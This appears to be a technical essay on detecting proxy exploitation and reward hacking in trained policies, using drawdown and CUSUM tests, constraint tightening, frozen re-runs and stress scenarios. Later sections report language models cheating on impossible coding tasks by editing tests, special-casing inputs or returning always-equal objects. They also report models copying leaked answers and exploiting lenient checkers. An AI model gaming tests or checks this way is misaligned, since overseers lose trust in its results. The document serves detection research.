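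A drawdown threshold that assumes normal returns is least reliable for policies that combine a high Sharpe ratio with a hidden tail risk. In the published thresholds for short-volatility strategies, the one-in-ten maximum drawdown is 18% deeper than the normal-returns benchmark at a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 73% deeper at 2. Landolfi writes that wrongly assuming normal returns matters most at low Sharpe ratios, but the opposite is true of these drawdowns.

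The Sharpe ratio is also uncertain. An estimate S from T years of data has a standard error of about √((1 + S²/2)/T), which is 0.71 when S = 1 and T = 3. The true value could easily be 0.3 or 1.7. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the one-in-ten drawdown from 18.8% to 23.2%.

Long memory has a larger effect. If gains tend to follow gains over long periods, results spread faster than the square root of time. In Landolfi's model, the spread over T days grows as T^H, and an ordinary random walk has H = 0.5. With H = 0.6 and the same daily volatility, the one-in-ten drawdown over 750 days is 1.99 times as deep as with H = 0.5, or about 37%. Almost all of the increase comes from the wider spread, which grows by a factor of 750^0.1 = 1.94. When Landolfi rescaled the returns so that three-year volatility was the same for every H, long memory made drawdowns shallower.

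In practice, the mistake is therefore multiplying daily volatility by the square root of time when daily results are related. But 750 days are too few to estimate H well, so Landolfi recommends reporting thresholds for H = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The drawdown at 0.7 is four times the drawdown at 0.5, so an owner who is allowed to choose H after a bad year can excuse almost any loss.

### Drawdown as a test for change

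Drawdown is also proportional to a standard statistic for detecting change. Suppose daily returns are normal with standard deviation σ, and their mean flips from +μ to −μ on an unknown day. The logarithm of how much more likely a return x is after the flip than before it is

[(x − μ)² − (x + μ)²] / (2σ²) = −2μx/σ²

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic, which Ewan Page introduced, adds these values day by day and resets to zero whenever the total would turn negative:

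Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ − 2μxₜ/σ²)

The total resets exactly when the portfolio reaches a new high. Between resets, it grows by 2μ/σ² for every unit the portfolio loses, so

Wₜ = (2μ/σ²) × (Mₜ − Xₜ)

For the imagined policy, μ is 0.04% and σ is 0.63% a day, so 2μ/σ² is about 20. Five days of returns show the match.

| Day | Return | Drawdown | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8% | 0.8% | 0.16 |
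| 3 | +0.3% | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 4 | −1.2% | 1.7% | 0.34 |
| 5 | +0.2% | 1.5% | 0.30 |

*Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) describes the same link between CUSUM and drawdown and adds that the change most likely happened at the last reset, which in a portfolio is the date of the last peak. An auditor can check whether the policy retrained or the broker changed its fees around that time.

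At the 10% threshold, the CUSUM equals 2, so the returns since the peak are e², or about 7.4, times as likely under a mean of −0.04% as under +0.04%. This ratio overstates the evidence because it starts from the peak, the date that makes the later returns look worst. An ordinary likelihood ratio needs a start date fixed in advance. If the auditor had fixed the date, a sound policy would have at most a 1/7.4, or 13.5%, chance of ever reaching 7.4, by the same inequality that limits false alarms in the betting test. This is also its chance of ever falling 10% below its starting value.

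However, it is certain to fall 10% below some peak eventually. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) explains that Page's method amounts to repeated testing. Here, every new high starts another test. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) notes that a CUSUM test will almost surely raise a false alarm eventually. Designers therefore limit how often false alarms occur rather than the probability of ever having one.

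Landriault, Li and Zhang (2014), in *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes*, give the average time until the first drawdown of size a:

E[τ] = (σ²·e^(2μa/σ²) − σ² − 2μa) / (2μ²)

The formula holds for positive and negative μ, so it gives both the average time to a false alarm and the average time to detect a flip. The results below assume 10% volatility and an average return of 10% a year before the flip.

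| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a flip to −10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 0.57 years |
| 15% | 8.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 20% | 24.8 years | 1.5 years |

Doubling the threshold from 10% to 20% makes false alarms about eleven times rarer and detection less than three times slower. The detection times assume the flip happens at a peak. If the portfolio is already in a drawdown, the alarm comes sooner.

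Drawdown matches CUSUM exactly only when the policy's expected return flips from +μ to −μ. If the expected return instead falls to zero, the right statistic is the drawdown calculated after subtracting half the original expected return from each day's result. For the imagined policy, this means subtracting 0.02% a day, so even a flat portfolio slowly accumulates a drawdown.

Auditors who count drawdowns need a rule for when a new one begins. Landriault and colleagues compare a recovery rule, under which the portfolio must first regain its old peak, with a restart rule, which measures from the current value after each alarm. In the long run, the imagined policy has one 10% drawdown every 3.2 years under the recovery rule and one every 2.2 years under the restart rule. But a policy that loses money steadily may never regain its peak, so under the recovery rule it can fall by half and still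 have only one drawdown, fewer than a sound policy has over a decade.

### Small gains and rare large losses

Drawdown may never reveal a loophole that a policy has exploited throughout the audit, because the policy has not changed. An exploit that pays a nearly constant amount on every trade produces no drawdown.

The policy that sells crash insurance is more dangerous. It reaches a new high every evening until the crash, so it triggers an alarm in only about 10% of audit years, compared with 33% for the honest policy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. A year without an alarm therefore slightly favors the hypothesis that the policy is selling crash insurance over the hypothesis that it is honest.

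The two are easy to distinguish after a crash, but by then the owner has already lost the money. Rej and colleagues show that an ordinary random walk rarely produces a deep drawdown quickly. For a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, a drawdown of 0.95 times the annual volatility is very unlikely to take less than about two months. A fall of 40% in one day after months without a loss is not ordinary bad luck.

Calibrating the threshold to the policy's own history doesn't solve the problem. Landolfi suggests resampling blocks of past returns to simulate new histories, but acknowledges that this cannot extrapolate to losses that have not happened. If every day in the log is a gain of 0.05%, every resampled day will be too. A strict drawdown limit can even encourage a policy to risk losses that have not yet appeared in its log.

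### Why a track record cannot prove skill

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove that the problem extends to any check based only on returns. They consider a skilled manager who beats a benchmark by a factor xₜ in year t, where 1.10 means 10% more than the benchmark. A manager with no skill can produce exactly the same record with probability of at least

1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

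The unskilled manager does this by selling options. Suppose the fund holds 100 and the manager wants 110. Each option pays 1 if a stock index falls below a set level by a set day, and the manager sets the level so that each option sells for about 0.091. Selling 110 of them brings in 10, so the fund now holds 110, just enough to pay every buyer. If the index stays above the level, the fund keeps the 110. Otherwise it pays out all of it. Foster and Young show that the manager can choose options whose probability of paying out is no higher than their price, so the fund has at least a 1/1.1 chance, or about 91%, of surviving.

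The probability that a mimic survives ten years in a row is 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 39%. The survivors end with 2.59 times what the benchmark would have given them, but if the options sell at a fair price, the average across all mimics, including those that failed, is no better than the benchmark. Suppose 10 skilled managers and 90 mimics each start a fund. After ten years, all 10 skilled managers and about 35 mimics have a perfect record, so only 22% of the funds with perfect records have skilled managers. None of these funds has ever fallen behind the benchmark, so no threshold on drawdown relative to the benchmark can separate them.

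Foster and Young note that it makes little difference to investors whether managers are deceiving them or just believe they can outsmart the market. A learned policy can make the same trades without any intent to deceive, because training on years without a crash rewards them. Foster and Young also mention earlier research in which the returns of many equity funds resembled those of selling insurance against market falls, though this does not show that the managers planned it.

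This result covers only what an outsider can conclude from returns. An auditor with access to the holdings can see the sold options, but needs daily records because the mimic has to trade only once per reporting period, using options that may expire the same day. It can hold the benchmark the rest of the time, so a list of month-end holdings could miss the trade.

### A falling true score during training

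Drawdown is much stronger evidence when an auditor can measure it on the true objective. Suppose developers save six versions (checkpoints) of a policy during training and can measure the proxy score and the true score of each.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| True score | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
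| Drawdown of the true score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Compared with checkpoint 4, the final policy scores 0.11 higher on the proxy and 0.21 lower on the true objective. Even if these scores are accurate, they don't show that the proxy gain depends on a loophole.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this pattern in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. They scaled the true and proxy rewards so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then trained policies on the proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. Their normalised drop height compares the true score at full pressure with the highest true score reached along the way. It is the drawdown at the end of training, so it does not count a fall the policy later recovers from. In the example above, it would be 0.21.

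The true score fell from its peak in 19.3% of their experiments. They generated the proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in different proportions, so this share depends on the mixture and is not an estimate for real systems. In most of the remaining cases, optimising an imperfect proxy did not cause such a drop. They also explain why the true score often rises before it falls. When the two rewards point in broadly similar directions, early improvements tend to raise both. Once the policy reaches the edge of what is possible in the environment, further proxy gains may require changes that lower the true score.

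Karwowski and colleagues knew the true reward and could calculate each policy's value. In practice, the developer has to estimate the true score from a sample, and random errors alone can create an apparent drop. Suppose a policy's true accuracy stays at 70% throughout training, and the developer tests each of 20 checkpoints on 100 new questions. Each estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will be about 8.6 points above the final one on average. As with the CUSUM, the error comes from choosing the peak after seeing the data. The developer can correct it by retesting the peak and final checkpoints on fresh questions.

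The choice of true score also matters. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model to answer legal questions with yes or no, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The model had learned to write until it reached the length limit, which usually cut off the answer line at the end.

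The true score tracked during training, however, stayed nearly flat. This score was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Before training, the model got 50% of the test questions right and 40% wrong, for a score of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for a score of about 0.03. A drawdown check on this score would have shown a fall of only 0.07, even though the model had almost stopped answering.

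Sahoo and Shenk also propose the Regret Gap, a measure of how far proxy gains have outrun true gains:

Regret Gap = proxy gain − α × true gain

They estimated α from the first tenth of training, assuming the two scores move together at that stage. The final gap was about 1.1. Because the tracked true score was nearly flat, this gap mostly reflects the rise in the proxy and does not by itself show that the true score fell. The correlation between the two scores over a moving window ended at −0.02, but a correlation near zero can occur whether the true score is falling or fluctuating around a constant value.

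Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, divide the proxy score and the true score by the absolute values of their starting levels, then subtract the scaled true score from the scaled proxy score. They call the difference the Goodhart gap and add up its positive values over training to measure the total damage. They compared three language models that started with different degrees of caution, meaning how closely earlier training had kept them to their original behaviour. The true score was accuracy on school mathematics problems. The total was 31.1 for the least cautious model, 43.0 for the next and 145.8 for the most cautious, and they conclude that more cautious training makes reward hacking worse.

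The evidence for this is weak. Three results would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The gap was also negative for most of the training, which means that the true score had grown more than the proxy, relative to where each started. One curve reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, since the formula would then divide by a constant of about 0.0000001, turning an accuracy of 36% into more than 3 million. Adding up only the positive parts of the gap creates another problem, because random fluctuations around zero also accumulate. Plotting the raw proxy and true scores side by side avoids both problems.

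All of these measures need true scores for many checkpoints. These are easy to get for legal and mathematical questions with known answers, but not for the imagined portfolio, whose true objective is secure pensions in twenty years. The closest substitute is to score each checkpoint in a simulated market where crashes occur at an assumed rate. If training moved the policy from the honest strategy to selling crash insurance, its average return with crashes included would fall by about 0.006 percentage points a day. Even if the auditor knew the honest strategy's average exactly, it would take about 70,000 simulated days for this drop to reach twice its standard error. A simulator can produce that many days quickly, but live trading would take more than 280 years.

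## Tightening a constraint and measuring the response

Constraint tightening is an experiment in which the auditor makes a limit stricter, or closes a suspected loophole, and measures how the score changes. Breach counts and drawdowns, by contrast, are measured without any such intervention. There are three kinds of constraint-tightening test, and each is used to answer a different question.

| Test | What the auditor does | What the result measures |
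|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new policy under the tighter limit | How much the best permitted score falls |
| Frozen re-run | Runs the same policy, unchanged, under the tighter limit | How far this policy's score depended on the slack in the old limit |
| Impossible task | Tightens the rules until no honest policy can succeed | Whether the policy succeeds anyway |

### The price of a limit

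Let V(b) be the highest expected return that any policy can reach while keeping its expected cost at or below b:

V(b) = max J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

The slope of V is the shadow price of the limit, the return the owner gives up for each unit of tightening. Suppose equities earn 0.06% a day on average and bonds earn 0.02%, and the imagined portfolio policy does best by holding equities up to the cap and bonds for the rest. With a 50% cap it earns 0.04% a day, and with a 40% cap it earns 0.036%. Each percentage point of tightening therefore lowers the return by 0.0004% a day, or about 0.1% a year.

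V is also concave, so each further unit of tightening lowers V by at least as much as the one before. Suppose the best policy with a budget of two breaches a year earns 8%, and the best policy with a budget of six earns 12%. An owner who tosses a coin each January to choose between them will average four breaches a year and a 10% return, so V(4) must be at least 10%. The same argument works for any two budgets and any odds.

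Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove this for several limits at once. Instead of tossing a coin, they average how often two policies take each action in each state, and show that a single policy can produce the averaged frequencies. If rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, there is also a penalty weight λ for which penalised training has the same best score as the constrained problem. This weight is the shadow price, and for any other budget b′

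V(b′) ≤ V(b) + λ(b′ − b)

Tightening a limit by a large amount therefore costs at least λ times the size of the change.

The coin-toss argument applies to limits on averages but not to a hard limit on every decision, because a policy that alternates between 40% and 60% in equities breaks a 50% cap half the time. Under a hard limit, V can jump. For example, if the smallest available futures contract is worth 30% of the portfolio, raising the cap from 29% to 30% makes the whole gain available at once.

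Experiments measure V only approximately. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gave a simulated car cost budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25, and the car's average returns were 13.3, 26.8, 31.7 and 32.8. Average return rose by 2.7 per unit of budget between the two tightest budgets and by 0.11 between the two loosest. But the car's average cost was 0.8 with a budget of 0 and 10.0 with a budget of 25, so it slightly exceeded the tightest budget and left most of the loosest one unused.

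The choice of training method can matter even more. Tangri and Calliess's walking robot scored 1,321 without a limit on battery use. Four methods trained under the same limit scored 48, 81, 123 and 203, so the apparent drop caused by the limit ranges from 1,118 to 1,273. Only the method that scored 81 reliably kept to the limit. The score of any policy that obeys a limit is a lower bound on V, so the difference between two such scores can overstate or understate the true change in V.

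The amount a policy's objective falls when each limit is tightened indicates which limits the policy would gain most from breaking. A large fall is not evidence of exploitation, since an equity cap, for example, costs money whenever equities pay more than bonds.

### Re-running the frozen policy

If the policy was the best possible under the old limit b, the fall in its score in a frozen re-run has two parts:

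frozen drop = [V(b) − V(b′)] + [V(b′) − score under b′]

The first bracket is the loss due to the tighter limit b′ itself, and the second is the further loss because the policy cannot adapt. Suppose the imagined policy keeps proposing 50% in equities after the cap falls to 40%, and a shield moves the excess into cash that earns nothing. The policy now earns 0.4 × 0.06% + 0.5 × 0.02% = 0.034% a day. Of the 0.006% drop, 0.004% comes from the tighter limit and 0.002% from leaving a tenth of the portfolio in cash instead of bonds.

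The auditor must also decide what happens when the frozen policy proposes an action that the new rules forbid. Trimming an order, rejecting it, or ending the run can each produce a different score.

### A loophole in a trade simulator

*Empirical Limits of Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning versus Gas-Aware Routing* includes a frozen re-run of policies that had 20 steps to sell a large cryptocurrency holding through an automated exchange. The exchange keeps a pool of x tokens and y dollars, and pays yq/(x + q) dollars for q tokens, before fees. With 1,000 tokens and 1,000,000 dollars in the pool, selling 200 tokens at once brings in 166,667 dollars. Selling 100 tokens twice brings in 90,909 and then 75,758 dollars, the same total.

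Spreading out the sales helps protect against an attacker. Pending orders are public, so a rival can sell just ahead of a large order, let that order go through at a worse price and then buy back cheaply. The simulated attacker did this only when the profit exceeded the transaction fee, so it did not target small orders. The reward was the money received, and training also penalised the average loss in the worst outcomes. The penalty took five weights from 0 to 3, with five seeds for each.

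An early version of the simulator forced a sale of any tokens left at the end, without exposing that sale to the attacker. The policies learned to hold back tokens for this final sale. After a one-line correction to the simulator, the study reran the same saved policies on a holding equal to 20% of the pool.

| Penalty weight | Flawed simulator (dollars) | Corrected simulator (dollars) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
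| 0 | 167,757 ± 1,108 | 46,845 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 159,229 ± 6,212 | 51,095 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 167,900 ± 892 | 52,795 | 69% |
| 1 | 168,359 ± 45 | 37,387 | 78% |
| 3 | 168,406 ± 22 | 19,792 | 88% |

In the corrected simulator, an analytical benchmark earned 58,751. At each step, it sells the largest amount that will not attract an attack.

The drop is unusually easy to interpret because all of it is the value of the exemption from attack. The forced sale comes after the policy's last decision, so a frozen policy faces the same situations in both versions until the sale and cannot lose money by reacting badly to the new rule.

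However, the policies did not hold back everything. They still earned 19,792 to 52,795 dollars in the corrected simulator, where selling a holding half as large all at once brought in only 82 dollars. Most of their earnings must therefore have come from smaller sales along the way.

The strongest penalty on tail losses led to the largest collapse, and those policies looked the safest before the correction. The ± figures measure variation across seeds, but according to the study, the forced sale also varied less from run to run than any spread-out schedule, so a penalty on bad outcomes favoured it. These policies would have passed a volatility check, and any policy on this task would have passed a drawdown check, because every sale adds money and the running total never falls.

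Exploitation may not explain all of the difference between penalty weights. When new policies were trained in the corrected simulator on holdings of 10% of the pool, those with a weight of 3 again did worst in the basic configuration, with 27,342 dollars compared with 45,863 for a weight of 0. A heavy penalty therefore seems to weaken trading even without the loophole. The simulated transaction fees were also far more volatile than those the study had measured on the real network, so the size of the collapse applies only to these stressed conditions.

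### Comparison with an upper bound

If no policy can average more than U under the intended rules, an average score reliably above U proves that the simulator or the score departs from those rules. This check doesn't require access to the policy or knowledge of where the loophole is. In the trade study, the policies earned up to 2.9 times as much as the benchmark, which would have exposed the problem before anyone found the bug.

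The benchmark plans only one step at a time, so it is not a proven upper bound. But the best policy trained in the corrected simulator reached only 79% of its score.

Proven bounds are often too loose to detect exploitation. Suppose equities have a daily standard deviation of 1.26% and an average return near zero. A trader who knew the next day's return, and could put at most half the portfolio into equities, would average about 0.25% a day. No legitimate policy can beat that average, but a policy that exploits a loophole to earn 0.10% a day instead of 0.04% would also stay far below it.

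The auditor also has to calculate the bound from the intended rules instead of running the benchmark in the suspect simulator. Without attacks, the whole holding brings in about 168,000 dollars however the policy divides it, apart from fees and the effect of other trades. The benchmark earned only 58,751 dollars, so it must have left much of its holding for the forced sale, where the attacker took most of the value. The flawed simulator exempted that sale from attack, so the benchmark would probably also have earned close to 168,000 dollars there, and an auditor who ran both policies in that simulator would have seen almost no gap.

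The study reports the benchmark only in the corrected simulator. Its figures show that the policies depended on the flaw and earned less than the benchmark under the correct rules. They do not show that the policies beat the benchmark in the flawed simulator, which the three-part standard also requires.

### Brittle policies and control policies

In most re-runs of a frozen policy, a tighter rule changes the situations the policy encounters as it makes decisions. Even a policy that does not exploit the proxy may then perform far worse, simply because those situations are unfamiliar.

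Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found such collapses in Atari video games. Policies trained on the table-tennis game Pong had learned to watch the opponent's paddle, which normally tracks the ball. When the researchers made the opponent stand still as the ball approached the policies' side, the policies played worse, although the game was no harder. The scoring in the original games had no loophole, yet policies trained with every learning algorithm tested lost a significant part of their score on variations of 17 games. Most of the variations were simplifications. To check that they were not harder, the researchers had 128 people play the originals and some of the variations, and the people coped far better than the policies did.

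A control policy serves the same purpose in an audit. The auditor puts it through the same change and subtracts its drop from the suspect's:

D = (suspect's score before − after) − (control's score before − after)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) describes the parallel trends assumption behind it, which is that both groups would have changed by the same average amount without the treatment. In an audit, this means assuming that a version of the suspect policy that didn't exploit the proxy would have lost as much as the control did.

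Suppose the portfolio policy was trained in a simulator that fills orders at outdated prices. The auditor corrects the prices and re-runs the policy alongside a control that follows a simple rebalancing rule.

| | Average daily return, old prices | Average daily return, corrected prices | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 0.060% | 0.025% | 0.035% |
| Control | 0.040% | 0.035% | 0.005% |

The control also loses a little, because correct prices make every trade slightly worse. D is 0.030% a day. If the four runs used separate simulated markets with a daily volatility of 0.63%, each would need about 7,000 days for D to reach twice its standard error. Using the same price paths for all four removes most of this noise. If that leaves the daily value of D with a standard deviation of 0.1%, about 45 days are enough.

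The result can depend on whether the auditor measures drops in units or percentages. If the suspect falls from 100 to 80 and the control from 50 to 38, the suspect loses more units (20 compared with 12) but a smaller share (20% compared with 24%). *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) makes the general point that trends can be parallel in logarithms but not in levels, or the reverse. The auditor should choose the scale before seeing the scores.

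The choice of control can matter even more. In the trade study, the policies with the strongest penalty lost 148,614 dollars from the correction. A seller that divides its holding evenly over the 20 steps would lose nothing from the correction, because it leaves nothing for the forced sale. With that seller as the control, D would be 148,614 dollars. With the analytical benchmark as the control, D would be only about 39,000 dollars, assuming the benchmark would have earned about 168,000 dollars before the correction. The even seller is the better control because it cannot use the exemption.

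A hand-written rule is a poor control for brittleness, however, because it does not rely on learned cues that a change might disrupt. A second policy, trained the same way but prevented from using the loophole, is a better control. The auditor can also apply changes that leave the loophole open and check whether the suspect and the control lose similar amounts. Economists run a similar test on earlier periods, but Roth and colleagues warn that this test often has little power to detect violations of the assumption.

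Further training is another way to tell a brittle policy from an exploiting one. In the example, the suspect policy could be trained for a while with correct prices. If its score returns to about 0.060% a day, that score was probably achievable without a loophole and the collapse was due to brittleness, unless the policy has found a second loophole. If its score stays near 0.025%, the old score probably depended on the out-of-date prices, although the training may have failed.

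### Step size and several limits

A small tightening may have no effect on a policy that exploits its objective. Suppose a policy sells crash insurance covering 30% of the portfolio's value, and the auditor gradually lowers a cap on such sales from 50%. The policy's income falls only once the cap drops below 30%. A very large tightening is also a poor test, because a change such as banning equities altogether would hurt almost every policy.

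A threshold sweep repeats the test at several levels of the constraint. *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (2026), for example, sweeps six ceilings between 1% and 15% on the share of problems that its audit scheduler may miss. An auditor can plot the scores of the suspect policy and the control at each level and look for the point where they separate. With six independent tests and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%, so the auditor needs to lower the false alarm rate for each test or decide in advance which level counts.

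If the policy is retrained at each level, the auditor should also record how much of the limit it uses. In a sweep by Tangri and Calliess, the actual breach rates settled at between a quarter and half of the permitted rates. Plotting scores against the permitted rates would overstate how much freedom the policies used.

Testing limits one at a time can miss a loophole. Suppose a policy can get around the equity cap with either options or a fund that borrows to buy shares, and either method raises its return from 0.040% to 0.060% a day. The frozen policy in the table below uses only options.

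| Rules | Retrained policy | Frozen policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods open | 0.060% | 0.060% |
| Options closed | 0.060% | 0.040% |
| Fund closed | 0.060% | 0.060% |
| Both closed | 0.040% | 0.040% |

For the retrained policy, closing either method alone seems to cause no drop because the policy switches to the other. This is consistent with the inequality that Paternain and colleagues' result implies, since both shadow prices are zero and the true drop from closing both is at least zero. If the exploit instead needed both methods, closing either would remove the whole gain, and adding the two drops would count it twice.

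Testing every combination of tight and relaxed settings takes eight runs for three limits and 1,024 for ten. It takes fewer runs to tighten all the limits at once and, if the score falls, relax them one at a time. However, this will not reveal an exploit that needs two limits relaxed together.

### Tasks that no honest policy can complete

An auditor can tighten the rules until honest success is impossible. Only success is then suspicious, so a policy that fails because it is brittle won't be mistaken for one that cheats. In a trading simulator, the auditor can do this by making prices follow a random walk, charging a small fee for every trade, and paying no interest on cash. No policy then has a positive expected profit. A policy could still profit by luck, but with 10% annual volatility, an average gain of 3% a year over 100 simulated years would be three standard errors above zero. Such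 a gain would almost certainly come from a flaw in the simulator or the accounts.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applies this idea to language models that write software. Ordinary programming benchmarks give a model a written specification and run tests on its code. *ImpossibleBench* changes the tests so that they contradict the specification. A "one-off" change alters a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3 when the specification implies 2. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. The instructions are to follow the specification and, in the strictest version, to stop and explain if the tests are wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

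Another language model wrote the changes. For the 349 tasks from real software projects, the researchers kept a changed test only if both the official solution and an empty one failed it. This step removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check on the 103 competition problems, which lacked standard solutions. Some changed tests may still agree with another reasonable reading of the specification, and passing one of those would be a false alarm.

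GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from real projects and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off competition problems. Models passed by editing the tests, creating objects that compared as equal to anything, returning a different answer on each call, or recognising a particular test and returning the answer it required. Making the tests read-only prevented models from editing them but did not stop the other methods. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but worsened results on the original tasks.

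These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting competition problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when stricter instructions replaced looser ones, while results on the original benchmark did not change significantly. Giving GPT-5 an option to stop and ask for human help cut its rate on the conflicting project tasks from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

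A pass proves that the model broke the specification on that task, provided the task really was impossible. It doesn't prove that the model cheats when an honest solution exists, or that training rewarded it for cheating. A failure proves less, because the model may have tried to cheat and failed. A model that passed none of the 349 tasks could still have an underlying pass rate of up to 0.9% at 95% confidence, if the tasks were independent.

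The pass rule is still more reliable than reading the transcripts. When Zhong and colleagues asked language models to look for cheating in successful runs, the models caught 86–89% of cases on competition problems but only 42–65% on tasks from real projects. In some of the missed runs, the model being tested had justified the forbidden behaviour as compatibility with older software.

### Cutting the reasoning short

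Unlike tests that use impossible tasks, a test called TRACE leaves the task unchanged and limits how long a model can reason about it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. TRACE cuts this reasoning off at several points and forces an immediate answer. A model that works out the answer should do badly when cut off early, while one that copies a leaked answer may succeed at once, even if its full reasoning looks sound.

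*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning the model was allowed to keep, and uses the area under the curve as the score. Suppose the auditor cuts the reasoning at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If the average rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the area is about 0.33. If they are 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, it is about 0.96. The threshold is the average score of the model before reinforcement learning, so the test does not need a separate honest model.

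The researchers trained models on mathematics and programming problems in which they had planted loopholes. In one version of the mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the automatic checker accepted any negative number. To label the exploiting answers, the researchers closed the loophole, either by supplying a wrong hint or using a correct checker, and looked for answers that no longer earned the reward. The evaluation of TRACE therefore depends on a test much like the frozen re-run.

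TRACE detected exploits better than a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of exploits found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. For a small model trained on mathematics problems with leaked answers, TRACE's F1 score came close to 1.0, while the larger model's levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems with leaked solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model stayed below 0.1.

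TRACE assumes that exploiting is quicker than solving, so it is less useful for easy problems and multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without much reasoning. A model that has learned to keep writing after it knows the answer will also appear to be exploiting. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on clean problems and adjusting the threshold. If the original model already exploited the loophole, the threshold will be too high. One small model stopped writing any reasoning at all, so TRACE had no reasoning to truncate.

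### Loopholes that no listed constraint touches

A closure test can detect an exploit only if the auditor thinks to tighten the right constraint. For example, if a policy earns extra return by selling crash insurance and the auditor tightens only the equity cap and the turnover limit, the policy's score may not change. A zero response therefore shows only that the policy does not depend on the limits the auditor tightened.

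*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related limit for language models trained against an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The checker would give the same verdicts if all the answers it accepted were correct, so the complete training record, including every answer, reward and model parameter, would also be the same. Any monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often whether or not the model is exploiting the checker.

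This result does not apply to closing a loophole, because doing so adds information from outside the record about which accepted answers should not count. Tightening a limit adds no such information if the verdict on every answer stays the same. TRACE can find unfamiliar loopholes, and in one experiment a language model identified the disguised answers by comparing problems with high and low scores. But the truncated answers still go to the same checker, so TRACE's evidence of wrongdoing depends on the assumption that wrong answers take less effort.

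Moya and colleagues propose directly checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct. Each check rules out every account of what is correct that disagrees with its result. In their experiments, corrections based on these audits reduced the number of wrong answers accepted and increased the number of correct ones accepted.

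## Stress scenarios and perturbations with matched controls

An auditor needs some idea of which loophole a policy uses in order to close it. A stress test changes the conditions but not the rules, so an auditor can run one without suspecting anything in particular. However, a policy can do badly under stress for many reasons, most of them unrelated to its objective.

### Scenarios and perturbations

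A stress scenario is a deliberately hard set of conditions. A historical scenario replays a recorded episode, such as the stock market crash of 2008, while a hypothetical scenario uses conditions that the auditor makes up. In a reverse stress test, the auditor starts from a failure, such as crossing the drawdown threshold, and searches for the mildest conditions that would cause it.

Suppose the imagined portfolio policy holds 50% in equities and 50% in bonds, and prices move too fast for it to react. If equities fall 30% and bonds fall 10%, it loses 20%. In a reverse stress test with bonds flat, equities should have to fall 20% for the portfolio to reach the 10% drawdown threshold. If an 8% fall is enough, the portfolio loses 1.25% for every 1% fall in equities, but its recorded equity share accounts for a loss of only 0.5%. The rest must come from other holdings, such as options that the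 equity cap doesn't count.

Historical scenarios are realistic but few, and the policy may have trained on the same data. A hypothetical scenario can include a crash that has never happened, which would expose the policy that sells crash insurance, but the result depends on the auditor's assumptions, such as whether bonds rise or fall when equities crash. A reverse stress test can find weaknesses that nobody thought of, but it doesn't show how likely the conditions are.

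A perturbation changes one feature of the input without changing the task or its right answer. For example, if the policy's input includes the date, the auditor can replay the 2008 crash with the dates moved to 2031. The best allocation for each day stays the same, so a policy that does well in the original replay but badly in the redated one has probably learned when the crash happened rather than how to respond to one.

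Poor results in either kind of test show that the policy is fragile, but not necessarily that it exploits a proxy. Suppose it loses 18% in a simulated crisis, and a fixed mix with the same equity share loses 15%. The market explains most of the loss, and the other three percentage points could come from slow adjustment or unfamiliar inputs. The Pong policies described earlier played worse against an easier opponent without exploiting anything. A loss under stress also doesn't show that the policy had previously gained on its proxy objective. To test for exploitation more directly, the auditor can separately perturb the features a policy might exploit and those that matter to the task, then compare the effects.

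### The Evaluator Stress Test

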